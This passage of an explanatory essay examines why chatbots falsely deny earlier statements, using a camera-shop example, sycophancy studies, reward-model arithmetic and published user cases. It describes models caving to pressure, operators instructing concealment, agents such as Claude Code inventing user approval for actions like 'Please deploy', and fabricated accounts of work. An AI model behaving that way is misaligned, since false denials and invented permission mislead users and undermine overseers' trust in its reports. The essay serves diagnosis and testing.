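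A fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38 percentage points more often, while a mild objection added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for the opinion and 22 for the objection. Ranking the models by their response to the opinion gave an almost unrelated order to ranking them by their response to the objection. Claude Opus 5 didn't shift even on questions where its own answers had been split, so the general claim that chatbots give in under pressure is out of date for some models.

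Pressure also shifted the models' yes-or-no answers toward "no", which could add to the tendency to answer "no" that Huang found in one Claude model. Models gave up an earlier answer much more readily if it was one they rarely gave, almost regardless of what the user said next. If the camera shop's chatbot rarely gave the 30-day answer, it would be inclined to abandon it even for a polite customer.

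Pressure may work partly because the user's message adds information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes to test this by attributing the same false claim to the user or to another source. If "the website says 14 days" has the same effect as "I think it's 14 days", the model's change of answer can be explained without a tendency to please the user. The study also considers what happens when the user can't see the reply, because behavior aimed only at gaining approval should then change.

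Several studies call this pressure gaslighting, but in them the user gaslights the model. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) tests appeals to authority, flat denials and emotional pressure on models that answer questions about videos. In *Don't Deceive Me* (2025), a user's false denial reduced one small image model's accuracy from 63% to 43%, while another's fell only from 77% to 71%. *SPINE* (2026) continues the pressure for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's last reply, so the exchange is more like an argument with a persistent customer.

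A chatbot that keeps denying the promise after the customer pastes in the third answer has the opposite fault, because it ignores a good reason to change its answer. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SYCON-Bench, for scoring this the same as resisting empty pressure, since the model keeps its position in both cases. A low rate of giving way can therefore hide the stubbornness the camera customer is complaining about.

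### Instructions to conceal

The shop can also cause a denial by adding an instruction to its system prompt, such as "If a customer mentions 30 days, say that we never offered it." The model can then deny the third answer even with its full text in the context. The customer can't see the instruction, but the shop can read and remove it.

A less direct instruction could also lead to a false denial. If the shop tells the model, "Do not confirm any return period over 14 days", the model can comply by answering, "I can't confirm that here." The instruction doesn't require it to say, "I never said 30 days." If it does say that, the instruction explains why it avoided confirming the promise, but training or chance may explain why it made a false statement instead of refusing.

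Removing the instruction and running the same context again should eliminate instructed concealment but not trained evasiveness, which is part of the model. Both can contribute to the same denial, because training determines how readily a model follows an instruction to mislead a customer.

### How training could reward a denial

In the strongest case for trained evasiveness, the people who rate replies can't or don't check the whole conversation, and the model need not plan to deceive anyone. In a common form of training, a model writes two replies to the same conversation and a person chooses the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each reply. They then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

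Suppose the camera shop's policy is now 14 days and the two replies are these:

- A: "The return period is 14 days. I never said 30 days."
- B: "I told you 30 days earlier, and that was wrong. The return period is 14 days."

A rater who reads only the last few messages may prefer A, because it sounds confident and contains no admitted error. A rater who scrolls up will see that A is false. Suppose that 70% of raters who don't check prefer A, but only 5% of those who do. If a share *c* of raters check, A wins with probability

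$$P(A)=0.7(1-c)+0.05c=0.7-0.65c.$$

A wins more than half of the comparisons whenever fewer than about 31% of raters check. If 10% check, A wins 63.5% of the time.

A standard reward model turns these choices into scores *r* with the formula

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If *P*(*A*) = 0.635, A's score is about 0.55 higher than B's. Training then makes replies like A more likely. These figures are also invented, but the calculation shows that training can favor such replies even if no rater wants a dishonest chatbot.

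The effect could then become specific to certain subjects. Developers also train models to avoid some statements, such as dangerous instructions or firm legal promises. Raters might mark a reply down for repeating such a statement, even when the user is asking whether the chatbot made it earlier. The model could learn both to avoid these statements and to describe itself as an assistant that doesn't make them. When a user quotes such a statement back, "I didn't say that" would fit both lessons. The model would deny the statement even when it was in the context, and the problem would be worst on the subjects where an accurate answer mattered most.

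Sharma and colleagues provide some support for the first part of this argument. They found that people, and reward models trained on people's choices, sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one. Wang and colleagues found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful software work as their own than unsuccessful work. Training that taught models to avoid blame could produce this pattern, but the models could also be inferring authorship from how good the work looked.

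### Evidence against a learned habit of denial

Ratings can also reward admitting an error. An apology can please a rater who thinks the chatbot was wrong, and sycophantic models often concede mistakes they didn't make. A third reply, "The return period is 14 days", leaves out the promise. It avoids both an admission and a false claim, so both careless and careful raters might accept it. Training on ratings may therefore favour changing the answer without comment more than denying the old one.

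Experiments on admitting errors suggest a less suspicious explanation for some failures. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using answers that each model could identify as wrong when questioned separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give a different birthplace when asked where she was born.

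The models took back at most about 26% of these wrong answers when they continued writing, and in one test only 1.5%. They had the knowledge to correct themselves, but a measurement of their internal activity indicated that they were treating the answers as correct at that moment, which is evidence against concealment. The models retracted more than 70% of answers when Yang and Jia shifted this activity toward "incorrect", and almost none when Yang and Jia shifted it toward "correct".

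The models were therefore probably not hiding an error they had detected. But the study covered factual mistakes in small models without a separate reasoning step, and no user accused them of anything. Further training in the study also taught the models to retract wrong answers more reliably, so different training might suppress such admissions.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the same error when it comes from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%, and *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the figure covers 14 open-source models without separate reasoning. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *Self-Correction Bench* suggests that the models had seen too few examples of self-correction in training. A model could therefore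 be bad at admitting errors even if training never rewarded it for evasion.

Some current models admit errors when challenged. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate result tables but made three unsupported claims about how an experiment worked. After the user challenged inconsistencies in the account and checked the source documents, the model listed what it had made up. "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine," it wrote. The session shows that the model can plainly admit a false statement it made confidently, but one session can't show how often it does so.

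Models may also tend to defend their earlier work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate their own previous outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to another model. That bias could more naturally lead the shop's chatbot to say "30 days was correct" than "I never said 30 days". If the policy had changed, defending the old answer would be just as unhelpful to the customer, but it wouldn't be a denial.

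### What each explanation predicts

More than one explanation may apply to a single reply, but the explanations predict different patterns over many replies. The table lists the pattern to expect from each if it were the only cause. These predictions follow from the explanations, and no study has compared all five.

| Explanation | Topic | User's pressure | Who is said to have made the statement | System prompt |
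|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained evasiveness | More denials on sensitive subjects | Denials continue without pressure | Fewer denials if someone else is said to have made it | Denials remain without special instructions |
| Stock phrase | Little effect | Wording about memory matters more than insistence | Also appears for the user's own earlier messages | Little effect, unless it contains the phrase |
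| Giving way | More change where the model was already unsure | The reply moves toward the user's version | Other sources may have a similar effect | Little effect, unless it encourages agreement |
| Instructed concealment | Only subjects the instruction covers | Little effect | Depends on the instruction's wording | Denials stop when the instruction is removed |
| Plain error about the speaker | Little effect | Can happen without pressure | The model may also claim the user's words | Usually little effect |

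A pattern in one column can still have several possible causes. If denials occur only when customers ask about returns, the cause could be trained evasiveness or an instruction about returns. It could also be a change in the return period from 30 days to 14, if the model denied writing its old answer because that answer no longer resembled what it would write.

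## Published user cases and what their records leave out

A user who publishes a dispute with a chatbot usually has one conversation and no copy of what the software sent to the model. That is too little to show a pattern, but a good record can still rule out some causes or show that the chatbot did not deny its own words.

### An argument about tequila

On 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user asked it for a drink made with beets, and it suggested a margarita. When the user asked for a version without alcohol, ChatGPT told them to leave out the tequila and add orange juice, which it said had a similar level of sweetness. Three messages later, it answered that people don't usually consider tequila sweet.

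The user pointed out the conflict. ChatGPT replied that tequila could still add sweetness, partly because of its "relatively high sugar content". When the user objected that tequila has no sugar, ChatGPT agreed, but repeated in the same answer that tequila's sugar content was relatively high. The user quoted the phrase back, and ChatGPT answered, "I was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar."

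The user called this gaslighting. ChatGPT certainly contradicted itself, but it never denied having written the phrase "sugar content". Instead, it rejected the ordinary meaning and claimed that the phrase referred to things like water and flavour compounds, which is not a reasonable reading.

The user published the conversation as text and said that nothing was left out. A missing message is very unlikely to be the cause. The user didn't quote ChatGPT's phrase when objecting that tequila has no sugar, yet the next answer repeated it and referred to "my previous response", so the phrase was almost certainly in the context. Lost reasoning doesn't fit either, because that version of ChatGPT wrote no reasoning trace. ChatGPT made up its explanation of the phrase afterwards.

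The record can't show why ChatGPT defended the phrase instead of withdrawing it. The user suspected that OpenAI's training on human ratings had taught the model to avoid admitting errors. But the model had also learned from a lot of text in which people defend their mistakes, so it might have defended the phrase even without the ratings.

Chance may also have played a part. One reader argued with ChatGPT about whether plasma is the most common state of matter. After one of its answers, ChatGPT did not concede in any continuation the reader tried, but it did concede after the reader regenerated that answer. The test was informal, but it suggests that a random difference in one answer can affect how likely ChatGPT is to concede later.

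Part of the original contradiction was also weaker than it looked. Other readers noted that many descriptions of tequila call it sweet, and the user later accepted that a drink might add sweetness without being sweet, though the contradiction about sugar remained. The chat is also from 2022, so it is weak evidence of how current models behave.

### JavaScript code and screenshots

A complaint about Perplexity, an AI search service, is closer to the camera example. According to a repost, the system denied having supplied some JavaScript code, even after the user showed it screenshots. If the account is accurate, the denial was false. But a repost is a weak record, because without the original files readers can't check how the conversation began, whether the code and the denial were on the same branch, or which model wrote each.

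The screenshots would also have been weaker evidence for the model than for a reader, because they reached it as part of the user's message. If the answer containing the code was missing from the context, the model could not check the images against it. The model still responded badly to the evidence by continuing to deny the code, but truncation, a switched branch, a change of model or a learned habit could each have contributed.

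### A denial with the prompt on file

In August 2026, the operator of a home-built chatbot system published a case with a much better record. The system stores past conversations and adds relevant passages to each request, and the operator logs every request in full. On 16 August, the operator told the system that they had finished a course on AI safety. On 22 August, they mentioned the course again and said they didn't know whether the system knew about it. The system replied that it hadn't known, had no memory of earlier conversations, and was learning everything for the first time.

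The log shows that the sentence from 16 August was in that request and in two others during the previous 15 minutes. The software had labelled the stored passages as turns from past conversations and named the speaker, so the model's input showed where they came from.

This rules out truncation and a failed search of the memory store. *We Are What We Remember* (2026) calls this kind of error a "realization failure", meaning that the memory reached the model but the reply didn't use it properly. In a "recall miss", the memory exists but never reaches the model. The term "realization failure" identifies where the error happened but doesn't explain why.

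The forgotten sentence was the user's, so the system was making a false claim about what information it had, not denying a statement of its own. The claim was partly true, since the model itself keeps nothing between requests, but the system was wrong to conclude that everything the operator said was new.

The operator considered four explanations:

- The model overlooked the memories, which came at the end of a long context.
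- It didn't count text inserted by the software as its own remembering.
- It used a stock phrase, which the operator's "I don't know if you knew that" had invited.
- It had a reason to conceal what it knew.

The operator couldn't decide between the four explanations and thought the day's events fitted all of them. Earlier, a logging fault had recorded a refusal that never took place, and the system had treated the record as its own memory. The operator had then accidentally sent it three draft test messages announcing the suspension of its opt-out mechanism. These events make the fourth explanation tempting, but they also made the conversation long and crowded, so a model could easily have overlooked something.

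About 20 hours later, during a scheduled run with no message from anyone, the system mentioned its retrieved memories and said the subject had come up before. So it could recognise such passages as memories at least some of the time. That makes the second explanation less likely to hold in every case, but the system might still treat the passages differently depending on how someone asks.

The reply may also have been a rare random sample, since the published account gives only one reply to the request. The operator could test this by rerunning the logged request. Outsiders can't, because the post quotes the sentence about the course but leaves out the personal material around it.

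### Instructions the user never typed

Claude Code, which disowned its own "Please deploy" message in January 2026, made a similar mistake in another session. Dwyer had asked it to find cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered as if it were Dwyer, saying that this was enough and that he would check the rest manually. Dwyer published screenshots of both cases.

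Dwyer's follow-up includes two cases from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then claimed that the user had given the instruction. In the other, reported by a user called nathell, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own answer as the user's approval. Dwyer notes that nathell shared the full transcript, which makes this the best-documented of these programming cases, but the reported problem was the invented approval, not a later denial. None of these 2026 cases has both a full log and a chatbot denying its own earlier statement in words the user could check.

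Even a complete transcript can mislead a reader who trusts its labels. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 17,305 entries labelled "user" in Claude Code histories. A person could plausibly have typed only 13.3% of them. The rest were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted. A "user" label beside "Please deploy" would therefore be weak evidence that Dwyer wrote it, both for a reader and for the model if it receives the same labels.

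Some readers doubted Dwyer's theory that the software had mislabelled the assistant's internal reasoning, because "Please deploy" doesn't sound like reasoning. They thought the model might have written the user's next message as well as its own. The raw output could help settle this, because it would show whether the model produced the marker that opens a user's turn. Dwyer's screenshots don't include that marker. Other readers thought the problem appeared mostly near the limit of the context window, but they had no count to support this.

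The fault that cleared Claude's reasoning in spring 2026 can't explain the January cases, because it began on 26 March. Willison (2026) notes that this and two other software faults caused two months of complaints about Claude Code. Users couldn't have worked out the cause from their chats.

### Which cases become public

People are more likely to post a conversation if it is alarming or funny. Dwyer suspects that users notice Claude confusing who said what only when Claude gives itself permission to do something bad. If so, harmless instances are missing from the public record, and the published ones make the behaviour look more dangerous than it usually is.

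Selection can also distort the apparent causes. Suppose that 5% of false denials look deliberate, perhaps because they concern an embarrassing subject, and that users post 40% of those but only 2% of the ordinary ones. The share of posted cases that look deliberate is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.40}{0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.02}\approx0.51.$$

These figures are invented, but they show how a type that makes up one denial in twenty could account for half of the posts. Some mechanical causes are probably also missing from the posts because users already have an explanation. A customer who sees a notice that the start of the chat has been cut, for example, has less reason to complain in public.

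Other cases go unpublished because the user believes the denial. A customer who reads "I never said 30 days", assumes they misremembered and doesn't scroll up has nothing to post. Public cases therefore come disproportionately from people who check. The August operator was an extreme example, since they were already studying this kind of system and had kept every request. They pointed out that only someone who is already suspicious, knows which records to check and can read the whole request would notice such a case. Few users of a commercial app can read the whole request.

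The best records may come from systems unlike the ones most people use. People who build their own chatbots can supply complete logs, but the memory software and instructions in those chatbots differ from ChatGPT's or Claude's. Cases from popular apps usually come with screenshots instead of complete logs.

### How often false denials happen

The frequency of false denials is unknown. The published figures that come closest either rest on very few cases or measure a different error.

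The August operator searched 88 requests that contained stored memories for phrases denying those memories. The operator read the two matches and judged one to be a real denial, a rate of 1.1%. The search may have missed denials that were worded differently. Even if it missed none, one case in 88 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 6.2%, treating the requests as independent. 88 may also be the wrong denominator, because a denial is unlikely unless the conversation touches on earlier chats. If only ten of the requests did, the more relevant rate would be one in ten.

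Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) used a much larger sample in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, combining three ways of storing memories with three ways of searching them. Other language models judged the answers and helped sort the errors into three types. The ranges below cover all nine combinations.

| Error | Meaning | Share of all questions |
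|---|---|---:|
| Retrieval failure | The model didn't receive enough information to answer | 11.4–46.3% |
| Utilization failure | The model received a relevant memory but still answered wrongly | 3.9–8.1% |
| Hallucination | The answer contradicted the memories the model received | 0.4–1.4% |

The operator's 1.1% falls within the range for hallucinations, but the two figures measure different things. A typical hallucination would be answering "April" when the memory contains "March". "I have no memory of earlier conversations" doesn't contradict any particular memory. Yuan and colleagues also told the model to say so if the memories didn't contain enough information. If the model wrongly said they didn't, the error would probably count as a utilization failure.

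The errors in the last two rows add up to at most 9.5% of questions in any one combination, so the rate of false denials about information the model had received could not have been higher than that in this test. The true rate was probably much lower, since most wrong answers aren't denials. The conversations were also between two people, so the model had no earlier statements of its own to deny.

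Results from one memory system don't transfer well to another. In Yuan and colleagues' most accurate combination, about 61% of errors came from retrieval. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of errors across three memory systems came after the system had found the relevant memory. Its tasks include choosing between a memory and conflicting evidence, which may be harder than looking up a fact. On that task alone, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while 97.3% of SuperMemory's came from retrieval itself.

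Collections of contradictory conversations don't show how common contradictions are in ordinary chats either. *VISTA* (2025) uses a dataset called RGM-Contradictions, in which every dialogue contains a model's reply that conflicts with an earlier one. The dataset is useful for testing software that detects contradictions.

A broad collection of real conversations would be a better starting point. Researchers used one, WildChat-1M, to study how users respond when a chatbot makes an obvious mistake, and identified 24 suitable conversations. They chose these for close study, so dividing 24 by the size of the collection wouldn't give an error rate, let alone a rate of false denials.

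The August operator asked other people with full logs to run the same kind of search and report how many requests they checked, even if they found no denials. Without that total, a result of zero is hard to interpret. If a search that catches every denial finds none in 300 independent requests, the true rate is probably below about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If it finds none in ten, the rate could still be as high as 26%.

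## Reconstructing the context and testing the explanations

A customer who reads "I never said 30 days" will probably argue with the chatbot, which makes the cause harder to find. Each new message brings the older ones closer to being dropped from the context window, and it may cause the system to summarize the chat or switch models. It is better to save the chat first, then work out what the model probably received before testing any explanations.

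### Saving the chat

The customer should first make a screen recording that scrolls from the promise to the denial without a break, and copy the text. The recording should include any version counter, any notice about summarising, and the model label beside each answer if the app shows one. It also helps to write down the time, the subscription plan and whether the chat was in a browser or a phone app. The customer should do this before retrying, editing or reloading, because those actions can hide the version that contains the promise.

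Next, the customer can check the export. If the file keeps branches, the customer can trace the branch containing the denial back to the first message. If the 30-day promise isn't on that branch, its absence is enough to explain the denial, and the customer can stop investigating.

The customer has reason to search the transcript for "30 days" personally, because another chatbot asked what went wrong may miss the problem. Bensen showed models from ten families an exchange in which a programmer had put off a task until later, and the chatbot's reply treated the task as something to abandon. None of the models identified the reversal without help, though this was only one exchange with one judge.

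### Estimating whether the promise still fitted

OpenAI offers a tool that estimates how many tokens a text contains, and Anthropic has a counting service for developers. The customer doesn't need the length of the whole chat. If the app drops the oldest messages first, the promise survives as long as everything from the promise onwards still fits. Let *D* be the number of tokens from the promise to the customer's newest message, *h* the hidden text such as instructions and memories, *r* the space for the reply and *W* the app's context window. The promise fits if

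$$D+h+r\le W.$$

Suppose *D* is 19,000 and the customer uses the free ChatGPT plan, which has a 27,000-token window. The promise was in the context only if the hidden text and the reply together took 8,000 tokens or less. The customer can't check that, so truncation remains possible. With a 256,000-token window, the hidden text and the reply would have had to take more than 237,000 tokens to push the promise out of the context, which is very unlikely unless the chat included large files.

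The estimate is therefore better at ruling truncation out than at proving it, and it can't rule out a summary.

### Recording the model, the memory and the date

The model labels on the promise and the denial matter most, and the chatbot's own answer about which model it is can't replace them.

The customer should also copy the memory settings and any stored memories straight away, before a background update can change them.

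The customer can then look for known faults on that date, and look again about a month later, since a company may disclose a fault weeks after it begins. Anthropic's account of the fault that cleared Claude Code's reasoning, for example, came out four weeks after the fault began. A fault on that date may not be the cause, because it may have affected only some requests.

### What a user, a developer and the provider can find out

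With the export and these notes, the customer knows which messages the model could have received, but not which ones it did receive. The camera shop can find out from its request logs, if it acts in time. OpenAI keeps a record of each response for 30 days by default, and developers can view these records or turn the storage off. If the customer complains after six weeks, the shop may have nothing left except its own logs. (Messages in OpenAI's stored conversations don't expire after 30 days.)

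Token counts can help even if the shop saved none of the text. Anthropic reports how much input each request used. If the 39th request used 33,000 tokens and the 40th used 14,000, something removed a large part of the conversation in between. When the service reuses text it has already processed, it splits the count across three fields, which the shop has to add together. If nothing was removed, the 40th request might show 500 tokens in `input_tokens`, 33,000 in `cache_read_input_tokens` and 300 in `cache_creation_input_tokens`. A developer who read only the first field would think almost the whole conversation was missing.

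Even a complete request log may leave out part of the context. For a few Claude models, including Sonnet 5, Anthropic's service adds text about how much context the model has available, which the developer never sends or sees. This text is unlikely to cause a denial, but providers can add other text too.

| Question | User | Developer with request logs | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the promise on the denial's branch? | Yes, if the export keeps branches | Yes | Yes |
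| Did the model receive the promise? | Only indirectly | Usually | Yes, if it kept the full context |
| What instructions did the model receive? | No | Its own instructions, but not text the provider added | Yes, if it kept them |
| Which model answered? | If the app shows a label | From the response record | Yes |
| How often does the denial recur? | Roughly, by retrying the answer | By replaying the request | By replaying it in the original system |

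Providers can also study many conversations at once. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the last answer and has another model write a new one. OpenAI developed this method to predict how often a new model would misbehave, but it could also estimate how often a model falsely denies an earlier statement. The method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

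Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test using public conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat instead of its own recent ones, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 rather than 1.75. Neither dataset would reveal much about the camera shop's own chatbot. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the ChatGPT data excluded business API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

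### Why the chatbot's own explanation is weak evidence

Most people would ask the chatbot, "Why did you say you never told me 30 days?", but the model has little to base an answer on. It might say that the message had fallen outside its context window, or that it had been trying to avoid responsibility, and either explanation could be right.

If the software removed the promise before the model received the context, the context may contain no trace of the removal. The wording of the denial also doesn't show whether it was an unlucky sample. By the time the customer asks for an explanation, the context includes the denial and the accusation, which can influence the answer, and a different model may be answering.

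*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) says that an AI's explanations of its choices are often plausible but may have no relationship to the computation behind the decision. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* goes further and warns that asking for such an explanation will "guarantee a lie", which is too strong because a guess can be correct.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), eleven leading models answered questions after the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it only 1% to 31% of the time. The study also tested a model trained to acknowledge such influence in its reasoning. Its acknowledgements had a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50 in the final answer, so a customer who saw only the final answer could do no better than guess whether the suggestion had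 influenced it.

People can also be wrong about why they did something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes classic psychology experiments in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. A chatbot's false explanation therefore needn't be an attempt to deceive.

The case for believing the chatbot depends on what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the privileged access hypothesis, the idea that a model can use information about its own processing that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment the survey cites, models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted that of other models.

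Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the idea more directly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. They also trained each model to predict the other's behaviour, using the same kind of data. Each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself, so the researchers found no sign of privileged access.

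Other results are more encouraging. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model learning a decision task became much better at describing how it made its decisions, without being trained to describe them. The study distinguishes a description that matches the model's behaviour from one the model gives because it is true. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) finds that models trained to explain themselves can describe their own behaviour better than their training examples do.

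These models had special training, so the results may not apply to an ordinary shop chatbot. Even perfect access to a model's own processing wouldn't reveal which messages the software had removed beforehand.

### Asking for a quotation instead

A better request is "Quote, word for word, the earliest message you can see in this conversation." It concerns text instead of causes, and the customer can check the answer against the saved chat.

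*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models are better at this kind of question than at questions about authorship. The researchers placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only the apparent source differed. In the main test, only 7 of 25 open-weight models recognised the assistant message as their own. The researchers examined six of those seven more closely and found that they named the last number in the message correctly at least 93% of the time, whatever its source.

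After the researchers altered the internal pattern that marked the message as the model's own, the models almost never claimed to have written the message, but they could still read it. The camera customer should therefore be safer asking "What does your third answer say about returns?" than "Did you write that?"

If the app drops the oldest messages first and the chatbot quotes the customer's first message exactly, the 30-day promise was probably in the context too. If the earliest message it can quote is the ninth question, the promise was probably missing.

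It is best to ask in a copy of the chat that ends just before the denial, because the context is then nearly the same as when the chatbot made the denial. If the question is asked at the end of the original chat and the promise is still visible, it was probably visible earlier too, unless the app has since switched to a larger context window. If the promise is missing, that is weaker evidence, because it may have dropped out only during the argument.

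Summaries weaken the test, because a summary might preserve the customer's first message and lose the third answer. A model may also overlook text in a long chat, refuse because the request resembles an attempt to get its hidden instructions, or make up a plausible quotation. An exact quotation of an unusual sentence is therefore much better evidence than a failure to quote anything. The sentence shouldn't be one the customer has since repeated, because the model could copy the repetition. "Can you see where you told me 30 days?" is a bad question because it also gives the model the words to repeat.

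### The replay test

Karvonen and colleagues used a method that is a good example to follow when testing what caused a denial. They gave a model the same prompt 30 times, counted how often an odd behaviour appeared, then changed one part of the prompt and counted again.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 runs when explaining code that picked a random number. When the researchers renamed the code's two settings from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently caused the error. A whole investigation, with 5 to 15 such changes, cost about $1 to $2.

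The camera shop could test the denial in the same way:

1. Rebuild the 40th request, with the same instructions, messages, model and sampling settings.
2. Write down what counts as a denial. "I never said 30 days" would count, but "I can't see that message" and "The return period is 14 days" would not.
3. Run the unchanged request at least 20 times.
4. Change one thing, run the new version the same number of times, and compare the counts.

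The person counting the denials should not know which version produced each answer. Writing the definition of a denial first also prevents the tester from adjusting it to fit the results. Similarly, Williams and colleagues settled their predictions and grading instructions for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real figures.

Rebuilding the request takes more than the visible text. For models that reason before answering, OpenAI advises developers to send back every item from earlier outputs, which preserves the reasoning. If the chatbot looked up the returns page, the replay should use the saved result, since the page may have changed. The shop should then compare the raw original request with the raw replay. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the hidden tags that influenced Claude Opus 4.5 entered the requests when the testing software reloaded saved messages, and they were visible only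 in the raw requests.

A customer without the logs can save the chat and then retry the fortieth answer about 20 times. This shows roughly how often the chatbot denies its earlier statement, but the customer can't change the hidden instructions, and the app may send some retries to another model.

Looking inside the model isn't yet a good substitute for replaying. Karvonen and colleagues asked AI models to predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour. Three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other.

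### Choosing the controls

The most important comparison is between requests with and without the promise. The tester should remove the whole exchange, because deleting only the answer would leave the customer's question unanswered. Removing an unrelated exchange of the same length instead, such as one about lenses, would show whether shortening the chat has an effect by itself.

If a replay changes the customer's question but keeps the old answer, the mismatch might itself cause a false denial. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied how a model classifies the beginning of its answer as its own or someone else's. When they replaced its internal record of the question with that of a different question, which the answer didn't match, the model classified its own words as someone else's.

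To test whether the topic matters, the shop could replace the promise with a neutral statement, such as "The camera weighs 450 grams", and have the customer say, "You told me 450 grams." The two versions must otherwise match. If the shop's instructions now contradict the promise by giving a 14-day return period, they should also give a different weight. Otherwise the conflict with the instructions, rather than the topic, could be causing the denials.

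The next comparison changes who made the statement. The tester can move "You have 30 days" into a message from the customer that quotes a shop employee, and change "You told me" to "Your employee told me". A small difference between the versions wouldn't be a sign of evasiveness. In *Who Flips?*, models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average when they were told that a counterargument was their own earlier work. All seven models did this, although they had no statement to hide in that task.

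The shop can then run the original request on a different model, and on the same model with parts of the instructions removed. It should also test removing instructions that look harmless. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model invented a file name because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. An instruction to answer in one short sentence could similarly lead a model to say "I never said that" instead of giving a careful correction.

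Each version should also have several wordings. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out experiments that changed several things at once and behaviours that shifted for no apparent reason when the phrasing changed slightly.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the result to expect if one explanation is the whole cause. "Present" and "removed" refer to the 30-day promise in the replayed request.

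| Explanation | Present or removed | Sensitive or neutral topic | Model or someone else made the statement | Same or different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Rare when present, common when removed | Little difference | Little difference when removed | Other models may also deny it when removed |
| Overlooked text | Some when present, fewer in a shorter chat | Little difference | Little difference | Fewer with a model that handles long text better |
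| Unlucky sample | Rare when present | Rare for both | Rare for both | Rare for the original model |
| Error about the speaker | Some when present | Little difference | The model may also claim other people's words | Depends on how well the model tracks speakers |
| Instructed concealment | Common when present | Common only on topics the instruction covers | Depends on the instruction | Other models that follow the instruction also deny it |
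| Trained evasiveness | Common when present | More common on sensitive topics | More common for the model's own statements | May disappear with a differently trained model |

The first column isn't enough to identify lost context, because a model with some other problem might also deny a promise that is missing. The low denial rate with the promise present distinguishes lost context from most of the other explanations. We would also expect a low rate there if the original denial was an unlucky sample, so the two are hard to tell apart unless the logs or the length estimate can be used to determine whether the promise was missing.

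### Working through some results

All the results in this part are invented. Suppose that the model denies the promise in 18 of 20 runs with the promise removed and in 0 of 20 with it present. This points to lost context, but 0 of 20 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no denials in 20 runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14,$$

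so the result still allows a true rate of up to about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

How much this matters depends on what the shop already knows. Suppose the length estimate gives a 20% chance that the promise was missing from the original request. Taking the worst case of 14%, the chance that it was missing, given that the customer saw a denial, is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.14}\approx0.62.$$

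If the shop runs 300 replays with the promise present and sees no denials, the limit falls from 14% to about 1%, and the chance that the promise was missing rises to about 96%. But if the shop can look at the original request, it should do that instead of relying on this calculation, because the request would show whether the promise was missing.

Now suppose that the promise is present and the model denies it in 15 of 20 runs, but denies the matched statement about the camera's weight in only 1 of 20. If the topic made no difference, a split at least this uneven in that direction would happen about five times in a million. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, and the model's tendency to deny its earlier statements depends on the topic.

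The disposition could come from training or from the shop's instructions. If the rate falls from 15 of 20 to 1 of 20 when the shop removes an instruction about returns, the instruction was probably the cause. If the rate stays near 15 without any of the shop's instructions, training becomes a more likely cause, although the shop still needs to check for text added by the provider.

Twenty runs are too few to detect small differences. A split at least as uneven as 3 denials on the sensitive topic and 1 on the neutral one would occur by chance about 30% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues avoided such cases by counting a change to the prompt as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, counting it as ineffective if it moved the rate by 15 or less, and leaving out the results in between.

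More runs can't make up for too few topics. Twenty runs about one promise and one weight provide a lot of evidence about those two sentences but little about sensitive topics in general. Ten different pairs with 20 runs each would be much more convincing than one pair with 200 runs.

### What can defeat the procedure

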